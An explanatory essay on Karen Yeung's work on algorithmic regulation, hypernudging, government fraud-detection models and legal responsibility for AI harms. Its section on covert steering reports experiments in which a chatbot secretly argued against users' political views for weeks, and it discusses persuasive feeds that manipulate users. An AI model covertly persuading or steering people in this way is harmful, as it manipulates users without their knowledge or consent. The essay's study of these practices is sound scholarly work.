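# Karen Yeung on algorithmic regulation, responsibility and legally trustworthy AI

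## Karen Yeung's career and her account of regulation

Karen Yeung is a professor at the University of Birmingham who studies how governments and others regulate technology, and how technology can regulate people. In AI governance she is best known for work on three subjects. The first is algorithmic regulation, in which decision systems continually collect data and use it to compute how to manage risk or alter behaviour. The second is responsibility for the harms and rights violations that AI causes. The third, which she has written about with co-authors, is "legally trustworthy AI", meaning AI governed by laws that protect fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. All of this work rests on a broad idea of regulation that she mostly developed before she wrote much about AI.

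Yeung studied law and commerce at the University of Melbourne and came to Britain in 1993 as a Rhodes Scholar to study for Oxford's Bachelor of Civil Law. She spent ten years at Oxford as a lecturer and a fellow of St Anne's College, and wrote her doctorate there, according to the University of Birmingham's *Professor Karen Yeung*. She also practised law briefly and is admitted as a barrister and solicitor in Victoria, Australia.

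In September 2006 she took a chair at King's College London to help set up its Centre for Technology, Law & Society (TELOS), which she directed from 2012 until the end of 2017. In January 2018 she moved to Birmingham as Interdisciplinary Professorial Fellow in Law, Ethics and Informatics, a post that spans the law school and the School of Computer Science.

Alongside her academic posts she has advised a number of public bodies. Most of the following roles come from the ADM+S Centre's *Karen Yeung*, a profile on the site of an Australian research centre for automated decision-making:

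- member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, from June 2018
- rapporteur for a Council of Europe expert committee on AI and human rights, for which she wrote a study of responsibility
- special adviser to a Council of Europe working group on AI and criminal law, from September 2019
- ethics adviser for the European Research Council
- strategic adviser to the Society for Computers and Law, the European Law and Technology Network and a UK research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems
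- adviser to a UK parliamentary inquiry that reported in September 2026

### Regulation and its three components

*An Introduction to Law and Regulation* (Morgan and Yeung, 2007) presented regulation to law students as a field of its own. At the time, Yeung's research was mainly on the overlap between public law and economic regulation. Scholars of regulation usually define the term more broadly than many people do, who take it to mean a statute with an agency to enforce it. In a prominent definition quoted by Koop (2015), the legal scholar Julia Black describes regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" according to set standards and for some purpose.

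Yeung thinks this is slightly too narrow, because some measures reduce harm without changing anyone's behaviour. Fluoride in the water supply, for example, protects people's teeth even if they brush no more often than before. The second edition of the textbook, Yeung and Ranchordás's *Introduction* (2024), allows for such cases by defining regulation as "intentional, organised attempts to manage or control risk", or to control another party's behaviour, through the exercise of authority.

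Regulation in this sense usually has three components: setting a standard, gathering information about conduct, and acting to bring conduct into line with the standard. The scheme comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. A thermostat, for example, has a target temperature, a thermometer and a switch for the boiler, and it cannot control the room's temperature without all three. Similarly, a law cannot control conduct if it sets a standard but gives nobody the means to find out who is breaking it.

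The 2024 edition of *An Introduction to Law and Regulation*, by Yeung and Ranchordás, opens with someone who throws away a yoghurt because its "best before" date has passed, although it looks and smells fine. The date changes what the person does even though no official is present. The drawback of such a wide definition of regulation is that it covers a great deal, including much of what employers and online platforms do to the people who depend on them. For Yeung's purposes this is an advantage, because she wants to ask the same questions about private systems that lawyers ask about the state.

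Data protection law illustrates these components. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, sets standards as broad principles. Organisations must handle personal data lawfully, fairly and securely, for specified purposes, and must hold no more of it than they need. The organisations themselves supply the information, as they must assess high-risk uses in advance, report breaches and be able to show that they comply. To change conduct, national data protection authorities can ban a use of data or impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover.

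In *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, Yeung and the Oslo data protection scholar Lee Bygrave (2021) seek to explain why so many people find this law bewildering. Their main finding is that it is an "innovative hybrid" of ordinary commands backed by penalties, a duty to build data protection into information systems, and "meta-regulation", under which organisations devise their own compliance systems and show the regulator that they work. They accept that the wording is vague and that small firms have to pay for advice that the technology giants can easily afford. But they expect the vagueness to help the law last, because its duties apply to the processing of personal data rather than to any particular technology.

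Yeung and Bygrave base that prediction on how the law is drafted rather than on measurements of how well it works, and they acknowledge several risks. Impact assessments may turn into box-ticking. The law relies on firms to police themselves, as British financial regulators did before the 2008 crisis showed how ineffective that could be. Many data protection authorities lack staff, including Ireland's, which has to supervise Facebook.

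Yeung and Bygrave also find the law's phrase "risks to rights" puzzling. Risk assessment began with harms that people can count. If a water purifier is expected to kill 20% of the fish in a lake of 100, the expected loss is 20 fish. Violations of rights cannot be measured this way, since any unjustified violation is a serious moral wrong. They answer that a use of data that clearly violates a right, such as a home assistant that records a household all day to target advertising, cannot lawfully go ahead. Degrees of risk matter only in borderline cases, where a higher risk calls for stricter safeguards.

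### Design-based regulation

The GDPR's duty to build protection into systems requires the use of what Yeung calls design-based regulation, which means steering conduct by building the standard into an object, place or system. A speed bump is the usual example. The ancient Egyptians used the technique when they filled in burial shafts to discourage looters, and media companies use it now when they put digital locks on films to prevent copying. In *Regulating Technologies* (2008), Brownsword and Yeung brought together the regulation of new technologies and their use as regulatory tools, two subjects that lawyers had only recently begun to take seriously. Yeung's own chapter was about design-based regulation.

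People can question, contest or break a rule, but a built-in constraint takes effect automatically. A driver who thinks a speed limit is foolish can contest the fine in court. A driver with an injured passenger can break the limit to get to hospital, whereas a speed bump jolts ambulances and joyriders alike. Copyright law permits some copying, such as for criticism or private study, but a digital lock may prevent it anyway, without giving the user anyone to argue with.

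Yeung argues that someone who could not have copied the film deserves no credit for refraining, so a world with enough locks would give people fewer occasions to act well. Political accountability can also suffer. In 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, pressed internet providers to filter pornography by default. The Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, objected that no legislation authorised the filters, so people would have no recourse when things went wrong.

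These worries deserve more weight in some cases than in others. Yeung has also written about medical error, and one of her examples is Wayne Jowett, a British teenager who died in 2001 after hospital staff injected vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, into his spine. A syringe that does not fit a spinal needle would prevent that mistake, and it is hard to see what worthwhile freedom a doctor would lose. The worries are more serious where people disagree about the standard itself, or where a fixed design cannot allow for justified exceptions.

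*The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2017), which Yeung edited with Brownsword and Eloise Scotford, widened the subject. Its contributors considered how technological change affects values such as liberty, equality and dignity, as well as which tools regulators might use. Bygrave wrote on building privacy into information systems, and other chapters covered precaution and private bodies' role in governing new technologies.

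### Code of law and code as law

Yeung's most detailed example of rules built into software is the blockchain, a record of transactions of which every computer in a network keeps an identical copy. Users can add entries but cannot easily remove them. Cryptographic checks let the computers agree on which new entries are valid, so strangers can trade without a bank or government office to vouch for the record.

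The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea that on the internet "code is law", because software permits some actions and prevents others. Yeung (2019) builds on this idea in *Regulation by Blockchain*, contrasting the "code of law", the rules that states make and enforce, with "code as law", the software rules that run a blockchain. Some enthusiasts expected this software to make state law unnecessary. They had to assume that the software would protect people at least as well as the state does, and that states would be unwilling or unable to interfere.

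Yeung rejects both assumptions. What a blockchain offers is "transactional security", an assurance that an exchange goes through as programmed. It offers little against dangerous products or unfair exploitation. States therefore have good reason to step in, and she expects the form this takes to depend mainly on what the users of a blockchain are trying to do:

| Aim of the users | Example | Relationship Yeung expects |
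|---|---|---|
| Evading the substance of the law | Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods | Cat and mouse |
| Carrying out legal duties more efficiently | Corda, a shared ledger developed by a group of banks | "The joys of (patriarchal) marriage" |
| Avoiding the cost and delay of legal procedures | Token sales to fund start-ups; solar power traded between neighbours in Brooklyn | Uneasy coexistence and mutual suspicion |

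Because the network has no central operator, states pursuing evaders target the businesses around it. American authorities closed Silk Road but left Bitcoin, its means of payment, alone. In 2015 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency reached a $700,000 settlement with Ripple Labs, which ran a virtual currency exchange, over alleged failures to follow money-laundering rules. Corda raises no such conflict, because its developers accept that the parties' legal contract prevails if the software differs from it. Yeung calls this marriage of code and law patriarchal because the code is subordinate to the law.

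Token sales are harder to judge, because liberal states respect people's freedom to make their own arrangements and take their own risks but also promise everyone the protection of the law. In 2017 regulators in London and Washington decided case by case whether a token counted as a security, a regulated investment like a share. Yeung's own test is harm to outsiders. In an example she borrows from the lawyer Philipp Paech, a firm goes bankrupt and its software automatically transfers its assets to one party. The general creditors never agreed to be bound by the code, and the law entitles them to equal treatment.

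Her main evidence is the attack on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Its founders had announced that the software alone would govern it. Investors put in about $150 million, and in 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code to divert roughly a third of it. The code froze the money for 27 days while Ethereum's users argued. Some of them thought that if code was law, the attacker had done nothing wrong and should keep the proceeds. The majority voted to reverse the attack by rewriting the blockchain's record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later concluded that the sale of the fund's tokens had broken securities law, but it took no enforcement action.

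The episode is good evidence that a blockchain's users will overrule its code when they find the result intolerable, but much weaker evidence that a state could do so. Yeung acknowledges that nobody knows whether a court could have forced the same reversal, and that pursuing intermediaries works only while intermediaries exist. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, see a move towards a "rule of code" that challenges the rule of law. Blockchain systems work across borders, often with pseudonymous users, and run their code autonomously, so no single operator can force a different outcome.

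### Nudging and its critics

Design can also steer people through nudges, which change how options are presented without forbidding any of them or materially changing the incentives. A familiar example is enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008), and governments took it up quickly. *A nudge one way, a nudge the other* records that Sunstein went on to run the White House office that reviews regulations and that Thaler advised the British government's Behavioural Insights Team.

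Yeung was an early critic of nudging, in a 2012 article called "Nudge as Fudge". She argues that many nudges work through inertia and mental shortcuts and give people no reasons, so they bypass people's judgement, whereas a law or public campaign would address it. Nudges are also easy to miss, which makes it hard to hold a government to account for them. She also objects to "the cultivation of inauthentic virtues". A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, applies this phrase to organ donation. A British task force advised against presuming consent to donate, partly because recipients had stressed their need to know that donors and their families had given the organs freely. England has since adopted presumed consent. In *The Dark Side of Nudging*, McCrudden and King reach a similar position through legal argument. They accept labels and warnings, but want regulation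 to be more transparent and more democratic than nudging on the scale Sunstein proposes.

Thaler and Sunstein reply that some choice architecture, their term for the way options are arranged, is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a form has to count a blank answer as either yes or no. Since some arrangement will influence people anyway, Thaler and Sunstein think it may as well be one that helps them. As a safeguard, they add that a government should not use any nudge it would be unwilling to defend in public.

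They are plainly right that no cafeteria layout is neutral. But that does not entitle officials to pick a layout because people will fail to notice it, and the need for some default does not settle who should choose it or who is responsible for the choice. The reply also fits a fixed display of food better than one that changes for each customer. In 2016, Yeung turned to this personalised kind of steering, which she called "hypernudge".

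### The European Union and the Council of Europe

Much of Yeung's later work concerns two European organisations that are easy to confuse. The European Union has 27 member states and makes laws that bind them, including the GDPR and the AI Act. It has a Charter of Fundamental Rights, and its Court of Justice sits in Luxembourg. The Council of Europe is a separate, older body with 46 members. The European Convention on Human Rights is its treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules on complaints that a state has broken the Convention. Britain left the EU in 2020 but remains in the Council of Europe, so the Convention still binds it.

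Lawyers tend to use "human rights" for the Convention and "fundamental rights" for EU law, but both terms mean the same kind of legal claim. The Convention and the Charter chiefly bind public authorities, and Yeung and Bygrave point out that courts have been slow and inconsistent in applying them to private companies. A person with a grievance against a company's software must therefore rely largely on ordinary legislation such as the GDPR.

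## Algorithmic regulation: using software to steer behaviour

Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* (2018; published online in 2017) applied her three-part account of regulation to software. Its full definition of algorithmic regulation covers systems that receive data in real time from the activity they regulate. The system continually uses this data to adjust its own operations, or to prompt a person to adjust them, in order to meet a goal set beforehand.

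### Eight types of algorithmic regulation

Each component of regulation can take two forms. The standard can be fixed, or it can be adaptive, meaning that the software revises it as conditions change. The system can look at what people have already done or predict what they will do, and Yeung calls it reactive or pre-emptive accordingly. It can then act automatically or recommend an action to a human being. Two options at each of three stages give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types, which an imaginary road can illustrate:

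| Standard | Information | Response | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Past conduct | Recommendation | A camera records a car at 38 mph in a 30 mph zone, and an officer decides whether to fine the driver |
| Fixed | Past conduct | Automatic | The same reading triggers a fine |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommendation | Software forecasts that a driver will exceed 30 mph and advises a patrol to stop the car |
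| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | The same forecast makes the car's engine cut out at 30 mph |
| Adaptive | Past conduct | Recommendation | Software resets the limit every minute, and an officer reviews the cars that broke it |
| Adaptive | Past conduct | Automatic | Software resets the limit and fines the drivers who broke it |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommendation | Software resets the limit and tells a patrol who is likely to break it |
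| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | Software resets the limit and restrains any car likely to break it |

Many speed cameras already work much as the first row describes, and each departure from it raises a different worry. If the fine is automatic, a driver with a good excuse can't explain it to anyone until after the penalty arrives. If the system relies on prediction, drivers bear the consequences of something they have not done, and a forecast is much harder to dispute than a camera reading. Once the engine has cut out, nobody can find out whether the driver would really have sped.

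An adaptive speed limit might well save lives, for example by falling from 30 to 24 mph when it starts to rain. But drivers can obey the limit only if they know what it is, and no elected body chose 24 mph. The road in the last row has all these problems, although it might also be the safest of the eight. Keeping a human officer in charge helps only if the officer sometimes disagrees with the software.

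### Hypernudge

Sometimes the person who receives the recommendation is also the person whose behaviour the system is meant to steer. Yeung (2016) examined this case in *‘Hypernudge’*, before she worked out the eight types. Search engines are one of her examples. A search may return hundreds of thousands of pages, and the user is free to read any of them, but most people look only at the first page or two of results. Whoever ranks the results therefore has great influence over what people read.

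Yeung's main comparison is between a speed hump and Google Maps. Both leave the driver free to do something else. The hump is the same for everyone, whereas Google Maps responds to a missed turning by calculating a new route from the car's position and the current traffic. She describes three kinds of feedback in such systems. The software adjusts to the individual's behaviour and surroundings. It sends data back to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes. It also adjusts to trends among all its users.

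A single change can also reach millions of people at once. When Yeung was writing, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking algorithm largely determined which ones they saw. Facebook had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between people.

Companies usually answer complaints about such practices by pointing out that users accepted the terms of service. Yeung thinks this defence fails for several reasons. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year. Complete notices overwhelm people, and notices short enough to read leave out what they need to know. Companies also collect data for uses they have not yet thought of. Facebook maintained that its users had consented to the emotion experiment, but Yeung doubts that even Facebook had such an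 experiment in mind when it wrote its terms.

Yeung argues that even valid consent to the use of one's data is not consent to being deceived. She imagines Facebook telling users that their feeds favour the political candidates it prefers. Users who stayed might then have consented to the deception, but hardly anyone would read the notice.

Her last objection is that consent is too narrow a test. She compares users with gamblers in a casino that studies their habits and gives them what they want. Such users take part willingly but are worse off in the long run, and a society of them may gradually lose its capacity for self-government. The philosopher John Danaher discusses her paper in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, published by the IEET, a technology think tank, alongside his own argument that government by algorithm treats people as passive recipients of decisions and denies their agency.

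### What critics say about hypernudging

Some writers expect competition to solve much of this problem. Yeung discusses the law professor Eric Goldman, who argued that if a search engine serves people badly, better ones will emerge. She replies that users can hardly detect what a search engine has left out, and that a few companies dominate the market.

In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) accepts many of Yeung's worries but thinks she left the concept of a hypernudge vague. He argues that personalisation alone cannot define a hypernudge, because simple technology can personalise a nudge. In one American programme, for example, text messages reminded school students to apply for financial aid, and the wording depended on how far each student had got with the form. Mills defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to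 feedback.

This definition highlights a difference that Yeung mentioned only briefly. A speed hump has no further effect on a driver who speeds over it, whereas Google Maps keeps issuing new instructions until the driver complies, arrives or switches it off. Mills quotes Lanzing, who wrote in 2019 that people cannot opt out of hypernudges "without quitting the service altogether". People can easily stop using a map app, but leaving a social network may mean losing touch with friends.

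Mills also doubts that giving users more control would help much. Suppose a feed scores each post by adding up its likes, its recency and its similarity to earlier posts, and lets users set the weight of each. Users would still not know how the company measures similarity. A journalist's 2014 analysis found that five variables explained 75% of the variation in Facebook's ranking, while a Facebook engineer had said the system used up to 100,000.

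Google Maps is a poor example of what worries Yeung, though. The driver chose the destination and usually welcomes the new route, so the app's persistence does no harm. Persistence becomes objectionable when the company's goal conflicts with the user's, as when a feed keeps people scrolling to show them more advertisements. Mills's definition does not distinguish these cases, and Yeung's distinguishes them only through her further argument about commercial motives.

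### How powerful is covert steering?

Yeung calls hypernudging "extraordinarily strong". She supports this with psychology and the scale of the platforms rather than measurements of how much it changes people's behaviour. In *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (2023), a later paper mainly about criminal justice, Yeung and Harkens accept that it remains unproven whether machine learning caused increases in online sales and clicks.

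A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that covert, continuous influence is always powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. Since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation, the researchers think earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

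The chatbot in this experiment could exert influence only when a relevant subject came up, whereas the feeds Yeung describes select what people see every time they open them. The experiment also measured political opinions, which may be harder to shift than choices about what to click on or buy. Even a small average effect can matter on a large platform, since a shift of 1 point among ten million voters would amount to 100,000 people. The result is therefore stronger evidence against her fear of covert political influence than against her account of commercial feeds.

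The strength of the open conversation does not support her either, because giving people reasons they can inspect and reject is different from manipulating them, as Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The effect of open persuasion also may not last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that an AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 when they contacted people again in September 2026.

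Yeung expects warnings to weaken nudges, and research on chatbots also offers mixed evidence on whether warnings weaken influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The AI in that study persuaded people mainly with evidence, which a warning gives them little reason to ignore. Mills points to several studies in which ordinary nudges still worked when people knew about them, although he knew of no such test of a hypernudge. Steering can therefore still work when people are warned about it, but a warning does not help people who never read it.

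### Algorithmic tools in government

Yeung has also examined algorithmic regulation by the state. She and Martin Lodge, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, first published a collection of papers from a workshop on the subject, which covered both regulation by algorithms and regulation of algorithms. They then edited a book, *Algorithmic Regulation* (2019), on ethical concerns, uses in public services and ways of governing the systems. Yeung's chapter, "Why worry about decision-making by machine?", opens the part on ethical concerns. In 2023 she coined the term "New Public Analytics" for the spread of data analysis through public administration.

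In one chapter of the book, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini point out that scoring methods are easy to reuse in different settings. The same technique can estimate whether someone will commit a crime, graduate or complete a task at work, although the consequences of a mistake are very different. Yeung and Harkens build on this point in their paper on criminal justice.

Yeung and Harkens distinguish "safety-critical" decisions, such as the design of a bridge, from "rights-critical" ones, such as whether to keep an arrested person in custody. An engineer's authority comes mainly from expertise, but a police officer's comes from the public, through the law. Officials must therefore be able to justify their decisions to the people affected, and Yeung and Harkens argue that this duty extends to the software that informs their decisions.

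Developers usually define a set of inputs and a desired output, treat everything else as noise, and rarely record why they included some factors and left out others. This works well enough in retail. If people who buy a certain shampoo also tend to buy a certain toothpaste, a shop can use that pattern to choose advertisements without knowing the reason for it, and a mistaken advertisement does little harm.

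In medicine, it can be vital to know why a pattern holds. One model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They did die less often, because they went to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. A hospital that treated them as low-risk would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

### A Dutch fraud model, step by step

A Dutch project called Waterproof shows how a technical choice can become a constitutional one. Officials wanted to find people who falsely claimed to live alone to get a higher rate of benefit. They could not directly observe who lived where, so they used water consumption as a proxy. They matched welfare records with annual water bills and looked for unusually low use, presumably because a claimant who has secretly moved in with a partner uses little water at their registered address.

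They also had to decide how low a reading had to be to count as suspicious. The analysis covered 63,000 people and flagged 457, of whom 42 had committed fraud. It flagged about ten other people for every fraud it found. A fifth of those flagged had innocent explanations for their low readings, such as a broken meter or a system for recycling water.

A stricter cut-off would have spared some of these people, but it would probably also have missed some frauds. Statisticians can estimate that trade-off, but their methods cannot determine how many honest claimants the state may put under suspicion to catch one who is dishonest. The cut-off, which developers treat as a setting in a model, is for lawyers part of a decision about people's rights.

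Yeung and Harkens propose five questions for such cases:

- Does the intervention affect people's rights or interests enough to need a justification?
- If it does, can the authority also justify the tool behind it?
- Has the authority published a plausible explanation of the pattern, and can people challenge the prediction?
- May it lawfully use this data for this purpose?
- How serious are the consequences for the person?

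The water project does badly on the later questions. People should have had a routine chance to explain their bills. The authorities also searched the data of 63,000 people to find 42 fairly minor, non-violent offences. The project came up in a legal challenge to SyRI, a fraud-detection system that several Dutch authorities used. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had not justified the interference with people's privacy.

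The question about consequences matters because the same fact can be the basis for both a harmless decision and an outrageous one. English judges have long used the dismissal of a teacher for having red hair as an example of an absurd decision. But a health authority could reasonably send red-haired people advice about sun exposure, since they have a higher risk of skin cancer and are free to ignore the advice.

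Custody decisions involve similar choices. A developer may want to predict whether a suspect will reoffend, but police records show arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where officers patrol and whom they stop. A model that predicts arrests accurately could still be poor at identifying who is dangerous.

### The case for algorithmic tools

People also make serious mistakes without any software. Yeung and Harkens mention the Guildford Four, innocent people whom British courts convicted on false confessions that police had coerced. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* notes that people adopt these tools partly to reduce such failings, and accepts that statistical models bring some consistency. But it warns against treating the tools as neutral, because the choices of data, objective and threshold affect accuracy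 and bias.

As a further concession, Yeung and Harkens do not insist that authorities prove what causes a pattern before they use it, because this requirement could rule out useful tools. Human intuition about which patterns make sense can also be wrong.

Consistency is the best argument for these tools, since two officers may treat the same suspect differently and a fixed model will not. A model is also easier to inspect than an officer's hunch, if its developers recorded their choices. But an officer's mistaken theory about water bills affects only a few cases, while a model built on that theory applies it to everyone in the database. This is a good reason for Yeung and Harkens's proposed rule, a demanding one, that authorities should not use a tool unless they can show that it complies with public law.

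### How other scholars have developed the concept

Yeung's three components can make data collection sound like a neutral first step. Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht rename them representation, direction and intervention, partly to draw attention to the choices involved in turning people's conduct into numbers. They apply this scheme to Uber. The company publicly emphasises its drivers' independence, but they find that its app measures compliance so closely and influences drivers in so many ways that disobedience is almost impossible. Drivers also have little opportunity to organise or use their own judgement. They know that Uber can exclude them from the platform, and this threat makes much of what the app sends them close to an order, even though it may look like a recommendation.

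In *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) introduce a journal issue whose contributors test the concept on this and other cases. They conclude that the concept is valuable because it directs attention to what a system's designers intend and helps researchers from different disciplines work together. This conclusion is partly Yeung's assessment of her own idea, but the article also describes several cases that fit the concept badly.

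Airline security software that flags a passenger as suspicious does not impose a penalty, but it does more than give advice, because the flag leads to extra checks that the passenger finds unpleasant. Bellanova and de Goede, who studied such systems, place flagging between Yeung's two kinds of response. Her definition also requires goals to be clearly specified in advance, and they found that security agencies may not do this. Two United Nations platforms that map haze and cyclones fall outside the definition because they recommend nothing, yet their designers still influence what users notice.

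Starting from the designers' intentions also makes it easy to overestimate how well the designers succeed. Another contributor, Festic, asked people about the algorithms they encounter in daily life and found that people do not blindly follow recommendations. Ulbricht and Yeung cite the contact-tracing apps that governments adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic, which slowed the spread of infection far less than their supporters had expected.

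## Responsibility for the harms and rights violations caused by AI

A fraud model may flag someone as a suspect because of a broken water meter. The developers who built the model, the officials who chose its cut-off and the authority that acted on the results all contributed to the mistake. In *Responsibility and AI*, Yeung (2019) examines who should answer for such mistakes. She wrote the study for the Council of Europe as rapporteur of a committee of 13 experts, who had chosen the subject in March 2018. It covers AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and leaves out military uses and mass unemployment.

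### The argument of the study

Yeung's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A society needs dependable ways of holding people to account for conduct that affects others. Peaceful cooperation and the rule of law both rest on them.
2. Responsibility looks forwards as well as backwards. Prospective responsibility consists of duties to prevent harm and bring about good outcomes. Historic responsibility is accountability for what has already happened, including repair.
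3. Those who deploy AI and profit from it must answer for its adverse consequences. Yeung calls this the principle of reciprocity.
4. States have the primary duty to protect human rights. Under the European Convention, they must also protect people from violations by others, including companies.
5. States must therefore write both kinds of responsibility into national law and give regulators the power to investigate and punish breaches.

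Both kinds of responsibility are necessary. A developer may run every test its role requires and still release a system that injures someone, and compensation alone comes too late if a system affects millions of people before anyone notices the problem.

The premise about states is well supported because it follows settled case law of the Strasbourg court, although the protection a state owes varies from right to right. Reciprocity is a moral principle, and Yeung offers little defence of it. It is attractive because a firm that keeps the gains while others bear the losses has little reason to be careful. But it does not settle how a software company and its customer should share the cost of harm, and it is hard to apply to a public hospital that makes no profit or a volunteer who gives software away.

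### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The makers of some machines no longer meet these conditions. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly. A system that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, may keep learning after its release and has to make mistakes to improve. Control gradually passes from the programmer to the machine and its surroundings. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, and that morality and law would have to deal with the resulting "responsibility gap".

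Yeung replies that Matthias relies on a narrow theory of responsibility, in which people answer only for what they freely choose. This theory focuses on whether the agent deserves blame and neglects the victim's interest in safety, whereas the law considers both. An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many legal systems also make people liable for damage caused by animals in their charge, however unpredictable the animals are.

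This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nobody can fairly be made to pay, but a weaker one to Matthias's claim about blame, because a dog owner who compensates a neighbour may have done nothing blameworthy. Danaher's 2016 article, which Yeung cites, describes a "retribution gap" that arises because people who suffer serious harm often want to see a wrongdoer punished, and there may not be one. Still, the gap is probably smaller than Matthias suggests. Developers who cannot predict a system's behaviour still decide whether to release it, and Yeung points out that society does not let drug companies sell new medicines without checks.

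### Four models and a hospital case

Yeung separates violations of human rights from tangible harm to health, property or the environment. In her view, Facebook violated freedom of expression in 2016 when it removed a famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, although the removal injured nobody. A self-driving car that hits a wild animal causes harm without violating a human right, while one that kills a pedestrian causes harm and violates a human right.

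For tangible harm, she describes four models from English and American law:

| Model | What someone must show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or culpability | A person chose the act and knew the relevant facts | Most serious crimes |
| Risk or negligence | A person failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk | Ordinary injury claims |
| Strict responsibility | A person or firm caused the harm, with no need to prove fault | Defective products |
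| Mandatory insurance | The victim suffered harm that the scheme covers | No-fault compensation funds |

Suppose a public hospital uses software to score emergency patients from 1 to 10 for urgency. The hospital used to give fewer tests to patients who needed an interpreter, so its records contain fewer diagnoses of serious illness for these patients. The software learns from these records to treat such patients as low-risk. Ana, who needs an interpreter, arrives with chest pain and scores 3, while a fluent speaker with the same symptoms scores 8. She waits four hours, has a heart attack in the waiting room and suffers lasting damage. Tomas, who also needs an interpreter, waits just as long with what turns out to be indigestion.

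Ana and Tomas can both complain of discrimination, and neither has to prove that anyone was prejudiced or careless, because responsibility for violating a right is, in Yeung's terms, strict. The hospital could still try to justify treating them differently, but it is hard to see how it would succeed. A claim against the software company would be harder to make, because the company has a duty to respect human rights only if national law imposes one.

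Only Ana can claim for an injury, and her prospects depend on the model:

- Under the intention model she would probably fail, since nobody knew about the flaw and chose to let it harm patients.
- Under negligence, much depends on how the court describes the risk. Few people would have foreseen this particular heart attack, but many could have foreseen that software trained on unequal care would reproduce it.
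- Under strict responsibility for products, the company would pay if the software was defective.
- Under an insurance scheme, a fund would pay her even if nobody could identify the responsible firm or the firm had gone bankrupt.

The same difficulty about foreseeability arose in a real accident in 2018, when an Uber car in self-driving mode mistook a woman pushing a bicycle for another car and returned control to its human driver too late to save her. Yeung thinks it unlikely that the developers could have foreseen this exact mistake, involving a bicycle with shopping bags hanging from its handlebars. But they could easily have foreseen that the car would misclassify some unusual object and kill someone.

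Yeung regards the choice of model as a question of social policy, which states should decide openly and democratically, because each model strikes a different balance between developers' freedom to act and other people's safety. She does not say which is best. In Ana's case the argument for strict responsibility seems strong, because a patient cannot inspect the software and the company can spread the cost of injuries across its customers.

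### What the EU chose for software

The EU made part of this choice in its revised Product Liability Directive, which was adopted in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defect even if nobody proves they were at fault. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

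Yeung had wondered whether a system could count as defective if it worked exactly as its developers intended. Under the directive it can, because a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by later updates under their control.

Even under strict liability, Ana would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and her claim was likely to be right. The company could avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless national law removes this defence.

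The directive also leaves Tomas without a claim, since discrimination alone is not a kind of damage it covers. It does not make a hospital strictly liable just for using the software, either. Europe has therefore adopted strict responsibility for those who make and supply software, and only for certain kinds of damage.

### Many hands, humans in the loop and interacting systems

Even with a generous rule, it can be hard to establish who caused what. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase "many hands" to computing in 1996. One firm may supply the triage model and another the data, contractors may label the records, and the hospital may change the settings. An update can alter how these parts work together.

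Yeung replies that courts have long dealt with accidents involving several defendants. The law can compensate the victim first and let the firms argue about their shares afterwards. This works for injuries like Ana's, but Yeung thinks prevention matters more for rights violations, many of which leave no injury to compensate.

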